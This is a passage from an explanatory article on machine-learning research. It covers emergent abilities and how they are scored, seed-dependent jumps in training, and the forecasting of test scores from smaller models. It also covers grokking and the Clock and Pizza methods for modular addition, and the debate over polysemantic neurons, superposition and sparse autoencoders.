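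A larger gap is that the formula does not explain why *p* improves. The exponent Kaplan's team measured for ordinary text, 0.076, is far too small to account for the improvement. If the loss on digits fell that slowly, going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would reduce it by only 18%. A model that started with *p* = 0.5 would reach 0.57, and its score on five-digit answers would rise from 3% to 6%. The loss on digits must therefore fall much faster than the loss on text in general, and the scoring method does not explain why. For LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on arithmetic began to fall more steeply at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply.

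The GPT-3 experiment also could not have ruled out a real jump. It used only four models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The edit distance might have changed abruptly between those two sizes.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities come from the choice of score, but they do not rule out emergent abilities altogether. They also concede that the best score depends on what people want. Four correct digits out of five are no use to someone adding up an invoice, so for that person the ability really does appear late and quickly. Token edit distance is more useful to a forecaster because it shows improvement before whole answers are correct.

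### Training runs that split into two groups

Nearly all the early graphs show one training run at each model size. Two runs of the same design on the same data can differ, because a random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to find out how much the seed matters.

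The addition experiments used 200 seeds at each model size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, wrote their answers in reverse order and had extra markers to help them line up the digits. When tested on 40-digit numbers, none of the smallest models could add them. Among models with at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer in the experiments that varied width, some runs could add the longer numbers, others could not, and relatively few fell in between.

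The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size. If the chance of success is 10%, 35%, 65% and 95% at four sizes, a developer who trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the third size has crossed a threshold. With other seeds, the jump would come earlier or later. In a similar experiment on counting, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose scores jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line.

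They also tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the two groups. Instead of accuracy, they used the highest loss on any token in each answer, averaged over all answers. This measure has no cutoff, and the groups remained. It uses only the worst token in each answer, which Zhao and colleagues defend by arguing that errors are rare and an average over all tokens would hide them.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers used the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly released model. They replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the text, most runs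 scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or more. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run reached that level when MMLU made up 10% of the text.

The runs also fell into separate groups by their loss on MMLU questions, whereas their ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump. So the split was real and specific to the task. But much of what the successful runs had learned was the modest ability to answer a multiple-choice question. Repairing a damaged model may also differ from training one from scratch.

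### The attention heads behind copying

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment an ability appeared. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Pythia's developers saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training, every 1,000 steps for most of the run.

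The main task is copying. The prompt contains a string and then the same string without its last token, as in "4 7 2 9 4 7 2", and the model has to supply the 9. Only that token is scored, so the model doesn't have to get a whole series of digits right. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, the models trained from all ten seeds learned the task, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the training step at which it appeared varied widely between models of the same size trained from different seeds.

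Within a single run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The model may have been improving before the jump, because a fall in loss from 7 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.1% to 2%. Still, most of the visible change took place in a small part of the 143,000-step run.

Two kinds of attention head changed at that point. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Then the first kind began to attend from each token to the one just before it, so the position of the 9 also stored the fact that a 2 came before it. The second kind could then attend from the final 2 to the position after the earlier 2, and copy the 9 from there.

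To test whether these patterns cause the ability, Baherwani and colleagues used a form of activation patching. They ran the same prompt through the last checkpoint that failed the task and the first one that passed it. In the failing checkpoint, they replaced one head's attention pattern with the pattern from the passing checkpoint. This changed where the head drew information from, but not the weights that determine what it does with that information. They ranked the heads by how much each replacement raised the probability of the correct token, then patched up to 16 of the top-ranked heads together.

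Patching let the model do the task before it would have learned to in training. Patching more heads worked better, so no single head held the ability. The method also worked for repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people received something. In the last task, the failing model's final token drew heavily on "John", but after patching it drew mostly on the correct name, "Mary".

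The experiment shows that the weights needed for copying were already largely in place, but that the model was using information from the wrong tokens. Patching the old patterns into the later model would test whether it can do the task without the new ones.

The explanation applies only partly to new prompts. Different copying prompts became solvable at different steps, even within one run, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the result for any single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important heads across copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. The sets overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance, but for one seed the overlap was only 1.4 times the chance level.

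### Why sparse attention patterns are hard to learn

An attention pattern is sparse if only a few of the available tokens matter. Nobody knows the ideal pattern for ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks in which they knew exactly which tokens mattered.

In the first, called a linear map, the model receives a random row of 16 bits and must produce a second row. Each new bit is 1 if the sum of three particular bits in the first row is odd, and 0 if it is even. The three bits used for each position stay the same throughout training, and the model has to learn which they are.

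The loss hardly moves until the model finds the right three bits out of 16, and there are 560 possible combinations. If the three bits are 1, 0 and 1, their sum is 2 and the answer is 0. A model that has found only the first two can still only guess, because the third is as likely to be 1 as 0. During training, the loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, each time because the model had solved one more position. At one of these drops, two attention heads narrowed their focus to the correct bits. The order in which the model solved the positions depended on the random seed.

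The hardest patterns were those in which about half the bits mattered, perhaps because there are more possible sets of that size. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits from 16 and about 601 million ways to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose them all. The model learned every pattern in rows of eight bits, but in rows of 32 it made hardly any progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns, in which one bit or every bit mattered.

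The second task uses a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. Each cell's new colour depends on the three nearest cells in the previous row, according to a table of rules. The pattern is simple because the relevant cells are always in the same relative position, but a longer row adds more irrelevant cells. An untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly, so with 1,000 tokens, each contributes about a thousandth of the head's output. With longer rows, models took longer to start making progress, and with 512 cells, none did within 10,000 steps.

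Baherwani and colleagues then nudged the heads towards the correct tokens. Even with 512 cells, the model began to learn after about 100 steps. The linear map also became easy to learn, so the obstacle had been finding the right tokens rather than the arithmetic. These are drops in the training loss, unlike grokking, in which a network has already fitted its training data before it starts to succeed on new examples.

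The experiments also suggest why larger models learn such abilities sooner. Adding attention heads consistently helped in both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the right pattern. A model with 128 very small heads could still learn the linear map, but it learned the automaton slowly because each head had little capacity.

These findings fit the idea from Michaud's team that average loss falls smoothly because it combines many separate skills, each learned abruptly. The idea might also apply to GPT-3's addition, since each digit of a sum depends on two particular digits of the question and a carry, but this is a guess. The Pythia models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the four tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether more complex abilities in larger models arise in the same way.

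### Forecasting test scores from smaller models

Schaeffer, Koyejo and colleagues (2024) named the practical problem in the title of their paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* "Downstream" refers to tasks such as answering exam questions, as opposed to predicting the next token. Scaling laws for loss were well established by then, but the evidence on particular abilities was much less conclusive.

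Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they depend on the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 4%, and most of the rest goes to words that are not among the options. The model gets the point if the most likely wrong option has 3% but not if it has 5%, even though the loss on the right option is the same in both cases. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together as LaMDA grew, until at some size they separated and accuracy then rose substantially. A developer would need to predict both curves accurately to forecast where they separate.

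Many forecasters therefore first predict the large model's loss from its size and training data, then predict its test score from that loss. The second step has some support, since models of different sizes with the same loss tend to get similar scores.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often the second step works, using 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested language models in 2024. The score followed a simple, predictable curve on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, the score changed direction, jumped, got worse as the loss improved, or had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate from.

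The 39% figure probably overstates how often forecasts would succeed, because Lourie and colleagues could see all the results when they judged whether a curve fitted. However, the figure comes from one set of experiments and one way of relating scores to loss. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

A trend that looks clean may not hold when researchers measure it differently. These forecasts use a model's loss on a separate body of text, and the choice of text can reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections, RedPajama and C4, using a question-answering test called CoQA. At a given loss measured on C4, the models trained on RedPajama scored higher. At a given loss measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 scored higher. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, changed direction in Gadre's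 experiments but followed a clean curve in another team's. The two teams used different numbers of answer choices, and their experiments also differed in other ways.

Some newer approaches try to learn more from small models. Several groups predict the loss on the test answers, rather than on general text, and then convert it into a score. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the task being tested and found that the ability could then appear in smaller models. A small model that fails a test may therefore have the capacity for the task and lack only examples of it.

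Neither approach removes luck. In the counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average score fell and then rose as the models got wider, because the share of successful runs dipped even though those runs kept improving. A graph with one run at each size could therefore show almost any shape, which may explain some of Lourie's irregular curves.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs two parts: the chance that a model will acquire the ability in training, and the score it will get if it does. If a large model has an 80% chance of reaching 95% accuracy and will otherwise score near zero, its expected score is about 76%. Hardly any run would score 76%, so a developer who can afford only one run would do better to plan for a 20% chance of failure.

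## Modular addition: a small network whose method has been worked out

Researchers have worked out how one small transformer does addition modulo 113, in enough detail to write its method as a formula. Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. A 12-hour clock works the same way. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

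### Grokking

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. In one experiment the table covered division modulo 97, and the network trained on half the entries. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely improved on the other entries until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

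Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking. It is surprising because a developer would normally have stopped the run early on, when the network had memorised its training examples and was making no progress on examples it had not seen.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. In a task about rearranging five objects, with 25% to 30% of the table available for training, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, the scores on old and new examples rose more or less together. On some tables, the network never generalised in the steps allowed. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it failed even when trained on 95% of the entries.

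### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. They found that it represents numbers as angles.

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced equally around a circle, with *n* at *n*/113 of a full turn. Then 50 is at 159.3° and 80 is at 254.9°. These angles add up to 414.2°, which is one full turn plus 54.2°. The number at 54.2° is 17, which is correct because 50 + 80 = 130 and 130 − 113 = 17. Going a full turn around the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113 because it leads back to the same point.

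The marks can also be in a different order. At frequency *k*, each number is *k*/113 of a turn further round than the one before. At frequency 14, for example, 50 is at 70.1° and 80 is at 328.1°. These angles add up to a full turn plus 38.2°, which is again the position of 17.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Writing *w* for 2πk/113, its attention heads and neurons combine the two numbers *a* and *b* according to the usual trigonometric identities:

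cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output layer then compares the result with every candidate answer *c* from 0 to 112. It does this at five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results:

score(c) = sum over the five *k* of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For the correct answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

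A single frequency would also give the correct answer the highest score, but only just. At frequency 1, 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse them. Frequency 14 separates 17 from 18 quite well but almost confuses 17 with 25, because eight steps of 14/113 come to 112/113 of a turn. Since 113 is prime, every frequency has a near-tie of this kind somewhere. Adding several frequencies works because their near-ties are in different places, as the scores for 50 + 80 show:

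| Frequency | *c* = 17 | *c* = 18 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The next-highest scores after 17's are those of 1 and 33, both 2.59. The table weights all the frequencies equally, whereas the real network gives frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times the weight of the others.

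### Removing frequencies from the network

Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the network really uses these waves to add. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%. The discarded parts were apparently noise or remnants of memorisation.

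They also intervened earlier in the network, on the activations of its 512 neurons. According to the proposed algorithm, only ten directions in those activations should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. In another test, they replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

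This is about as good as evidence for a mechanism gets. The explanation also holds on new inputs, although this task makes that unusually easy to establish. Researchers can check all 12,769 questions, and the network cannot be given any others because it has no symbol for numbers above 112. A few details remain unexplained. The other 79 neurons fit the formulas less well, and the five cosines leave 5% of the variation in the scores unaccounted for.

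### Progress before the visible jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues looked for signs of it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, which change gradually while the test score stays flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the network's output scores, so it falls as the algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

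For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised. Over the next 8,000, its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network switched to the algorithm, even for sums it already got right. Most of the algorithm was in place before test loss dropped suddenly, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

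Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Memorising thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than using a single algorithm that covers them all, so weight decay gradually favours the algorithm. Varma and colleagues used a similar theory of competition between the two solutions to predict that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising after further training on a small enough dataset. Experiments confirmed this "ungrokking", as Barez and colleagues describe.

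But weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the division network in Power's experiment grokked without it. Nanda's networks, by contrast, did not grok without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights.

The progress measures are also of limited use as a warning system, because researchers must know which frequencies the finished network will use to calculate them. Nanda's team learned this only by studying the finished network, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

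### Clocks and pizzas

A different network may do the same sums differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention tended to use the method Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that the network always drew equally on both numbers, it learned a different method, which they call the Pizza.

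The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line, or which thin slice around it, the midpoint is in. The score at one frequency is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. When the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, the first factor is zero and the sum can't be worked out from the midpoint. On a 12-hour clock, the centre is the midpoint of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10.

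Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the fixed-attention network. With only one of its circles, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because each circle worked for some of the differences where the others failed. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

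Both complete networks answered every sum correctly, so testing their answers could not have told them apart. Which method a network learned depended on seemingly minor design decisions. As Zhong and colleagues gradually strengthened the attention, the networks switched rather sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched only at higher attention strengths.

Most of the networks fitted neither description. By Zhong's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve. Zhong and colleagues left those methods for later work.

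*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one strategy. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the network picks the number common to all the sets. In the example above, frequency 14 leaves both 17 and 25 as candidates. This is a reasonable way to unify the two methods, but it omits the difference that matters for predicting errors, which is that damage makes a Pizza network, but not a Clock network, fail on opposite numbers.

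### Theories of when grokking happens

Newer work tries to derive grokking from the equations of training instead of reconstructing it afterwards. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses networks with one hidden layer and divides their training into three stages. First, the output layer fits the training examples using the hidden neurons' random features, which amounts to memorising. The training signal reaching the hidden neurons then contains usable information about the answers, and each neuron develops its own feature. For modular addition, Tian proves under simplifying assumptions that each of these features is a wave of a single frequency. In the last stage, neurons with similar features push one another apart, and the signal shifts towards features that are still missing.

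The theory also predicts how much data the network needs. The addition table modulo *M* has *M*² entries, but a number of examples proportional to *M* log *M* is enough to keep the useful features stable. The network therefore needs a smaller share of the table as *M* grows, and the share for *M* = 127 should be a little over a quarter of the share for *M* = 23. Tian's experiments followed the predicted curve closely.

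In this theory, weight decay controls the speed of the second stage because it keeps the training signal from vanishing once the network has fitted its examples. But a large initial learning rate can also give the hidden neurons enough signal, so Tian concludes that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for grokking. That would be consistent with cases like Power's division network. The theory does not cover how long the network takes to move between stages.

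In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues predict that the delay before a network generalises is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, so halving either one should double the delay. Experiments on a simple network across a grid of 7,560 settings confirmed this where weight decay was weak, and a smaller grid of experiments on transformers showed the same scaling. With too much weight decay, the networks never generalised, and with more still they could not even fit the training data.

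Their theory also suggests that the jump can be sharp for the same reason as on multiple-choice tests. The scores change smoothly, but in many sums the correct answer's score passes that of the highest-scoring wrong answer at about the same time.

Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the timing rule alone does not show that the theory identifies the right cause. Linear models, which learn no new features, can follow the same rule. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in one such model, ridge regression, and notes that earlier explanations had not been rigorous from start to finish.

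Researchers have also made progress on predicting what the network will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which then compete. The winner is usually the frequency that was strongest at the start and whose input and output waves were best aligned, so the initial weights largely determine which frequency a neuron ends up with.

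In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained networks to combine pairs of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Before training, they calculated from the rules of the task a set of 16 dimensions, out of 120, in which the network should end up representing the rearrangements. Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 steps to grok, while networks whose representations had to stay within those 16 dimensions took 150.

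Networks that started in the 16 dimensions but were then free to leave them still needed only 240 to 270 steps, which suggests that the restriction did not help merely by making memorisation harder. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the long delay is the time training takes to find the right dimensions. They have made much progress towards predicting the outcome in advance for tasks of this kind, but the calculation requires the complete table of correct answers.

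It is less clear how much grokking matters outside such tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the size of the initial weights can determine whether grokking occurs. Grokking is therefore not limited to arithmetic, but a long delay before a network generalises may often result from the training set-up.

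### Why this has not worked for a whole language model

Nanda's network has fewer than 230,000 parameters, and Kimi K3 has about twelve million times as many. Nanda's network also only does modular addition, whereas a language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, grammar, geography and much else. A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to list, let alone test.

The researchers also knew what a correct solution could look like. Mathematicians had long used waves to describe modular arithmetic, so when Nanda's team found waves in the weights, they could recognise them and write down the rest of the algorithm. Even the more predictive work depends on this kind of knowledge, since Jeong's calculation starts from the rules of the task. No comparable formula exists for summarising a contract or judging whether a joke is funny. A language model may well also have several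 methods for the same job, as the experiments with Clocks and Pizzas suggest.

Finally, Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this particular task. To study larger models in the same way, they say, researchers would need to automate the analysis and find progress measures that do not depend on the task.

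## The cat-and-car neuron: how concepts are stored

To explain a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, researchers must first know what its parts represent. The obvious first step is to run thousands of inputs through the network, find those that activate a given neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this for InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google, and found a neuron that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

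Researchers could not see what cats and cars had in common. For years afterwards, the standard view, as given in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, was that the neuron had simply ended up with two unrelated features. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and language models seemed to be full of them. In one small model, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that browsers send to websites. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in large language models.

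Such neurons make a network's weights very hard to interpret. Suppose a large weight connects the cat-and-car neuron to a later neuron that detects wheels. The weight makes sense for cars, but a researcher can't tell what it does when the picture shows a cat.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a model represents features as overlapping directions. Liu and Gore's theory of scaling laws is also based on superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with two neurons that store five concepts.

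The activations of two neurons, A and B, can serve as the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper. Five concepts each get an arrow of length 1 from the centre, spaced 72° apart: dog at 0°, along neuron A's axis, apple at 72°, heart at 144°, piano at 216° and rain at 288°. When the input contains a dog, the point moves to the tip of the dog arrow.

Neuron B's activation is the height of the point on the paper. It is 0.95 for apple, 0.59 for heart, zero for dog and negative for the other two. Anyone who studied neuron B alone would conclude that it fires for apples and hearts, and would search for a common feature without finding one.

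The later layers can still recover the concepts by measuring how far the point lies along each arrow. When only one concept is present, this reading is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and the one being read:

| Arrow | Reading for a dog | Reading for a dog and a heart |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Apple, 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Heart, 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Piano, 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
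| Rain, 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

A dog on its own also gives a reading of 0.31 for apple and for rain, because cos 72° is 0.31. The network can remove this interference by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting anything negative to zero, which leaves 0.69 for dog and zero for the rest. But when a dog and a heart appear together, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly at apple. After this correction, the network detects an apple but not the dog or the heart.

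Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if the features are rarely active together. If the five features occur independently, two or more appear together in about one input in 1,000 when each is present in 1% of inputs, but in 81% of inputs when each is present half the time. A real layer also has much more room than a sheet of paper. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so the layer could hold far more than 1,000 rare features with little interference.

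A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways such neurons can arise. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. If a network stored only cats and cars, at 45° and 135°, neuron B would respond equally to both, even though there are as many neurons as features and the two features don't interfere.

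### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If superposition is the problem, researchers need to find the arrows. From 2023 they did this mainly with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which takes a layer's activations, *x*, and computes a strength for each of *m* candidate features, where *m* is usually much larger than the number of neurons. The strengths can't be negative. It then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, an arrow of length 1, and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*. Training adjusts the directions and the way the strengths are computed so as to minimise

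‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the strengths. The researcher chooses λ, and a larger value gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

For an apple, the two neurons' activations are 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder could rebuild this point perfectly from arrows along the two neurons' own axes, with strengths that add up to 1.26, or from the apple arrow alone, with a strength of 1. The apple arrow gives a smaller penalty because its total strength is lower. Over many inputs, this pressure should lead the autoencoder to the five real features without anyone specifying them in advance.

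The autoencoder can also make the same mistake as the network. Rebuilding a dog and a heart together from their own arrows takes a total strength of 2, but the apple arrow does it with 0.62, so the autoencoder would choose the apple.

In 2023 researchers at Anthropic applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and split these into more than 4,000 features. Many were much easier to describe than the neurons, and one seemed to stand for God. A year later the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) describes features for San Francisco, lithium, immunology and function calls in code. Near the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge were others for Alcatraz and for *Vertigo*, the Hitchcock film set in the same city.

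The researchers could also amplify or suppress a feature and watch Claude's answers change. This showed that the features they adjusted could influence what the model wrote, but not that they had found every feature. Anthropic's team had found millions but had no estimate of the total, and they wrote that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had.

### Why sparse autoencoders disappointed

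By 2025 the method had lost much of its appeal. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different features. Features that had looked precise also turned out to be vague. The feature for God might fire on any awe-inspiring passage, or on text with no apparent connection to religion.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the scores that researchers used to judge the features. To score a feature, a language model writes a short description of it, then uses the description to predict where the feature will fire. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers whose weights were still random, and the features scored about as well as those from trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing about God or immunology, but it still converts the same word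 into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for that word, and a description like "fires on the word *lithium*" easily scores well.

This result is a reason to doubt the scores more than the features. The features in a trained network may well be real, but a good score isn't a reason to think they are. Interventions such as Anthropic's are better evidence.

Google DeepMind then reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Ordinary linear probes did better at one of these tasks, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* records that the company gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Probes have an advantage in this comparison because they learn from labelled examples of what they have to detect. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would find things nobody had thought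 to label, which is harder to test. Sparse autoencoders have had some commercial use. Goodfire, an interpretability company, lists a system for detecting personal information that it deployed with the Japanese company Rakuten.

### The same neuron as a V-shape detector

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata, who had helped to introduce the cat-and-car neuron in 2020. In it he argues that most of this work had set out to solve the wrong problem. He looked again at the images that activated the neuron and concluded that it was detecting a V shape, which appears both in a cat's face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

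The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. Round shapes inhibit it, and it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. "V shape" explains the neuron's behaviour better than "cats and cars" because it covers all these cases, including those where the neuron does not respond. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. Later neurons could combine the V with fur to recognise a cat or with headlights to recognise a car.

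One reinterpreted neuron is weak evidence against superposition, but Cammarata also reconsiders the circuit that introduced the idea. In 2020 the team showed a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Cammarata's most informative experiment was to retrain InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added design changes that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, kept the network's size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest versions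 should have had the most confusing neurons. Cammarata reports that their neurons instead stood for broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

The two theories predict different results here, so this is evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1. That evidence depends on a judgement about what counts as easy to interpret, which someone with no stake in the answer should repeat. The result also may not apply to language models, which have much more to represent than a network that sorts photographs.

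Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic develop through what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one feature and then comes to detect others, each related to one it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", someone who saw only the finished neuron might well conclude that the network had combined two unrelated features.

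Researchers can test this idea by following a neuron through the saved checkpoints of a training run. If the idea is right, each new response should grow out of an existing one. Under superposition, an unrelated response could appear at any time, as long as it rarely coincided with the others. Cammarata says he has seen the branching pattern everywhere he has looked.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

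The objection has some force. One of Cammarata's neurons tracks the righteousness people feel when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. With descriptions this elaborate, a determined reader could probably find a phrase to connect almost any two things. Such a phrase is justified only if it correctly predicts when the neuron will fire on text the reader has not seen.

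### From 1.7% to 90%

The most widely repeated numbers in the debate were 1.7% and 90%. In 2023 Cammarata started a project at OpenAI to describe neurons automatically. It found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. In the new essay, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

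A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In Qwen3-32B, as in most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. The first, called the gate, is either positive or close to zero, and the second can be positive or negative. If the gate is 3, the activation is 6 when the second number is 2 and −6 when it is −2. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the running total that later layers use, so at −6 it subtracts exactly what it would have added at 6.

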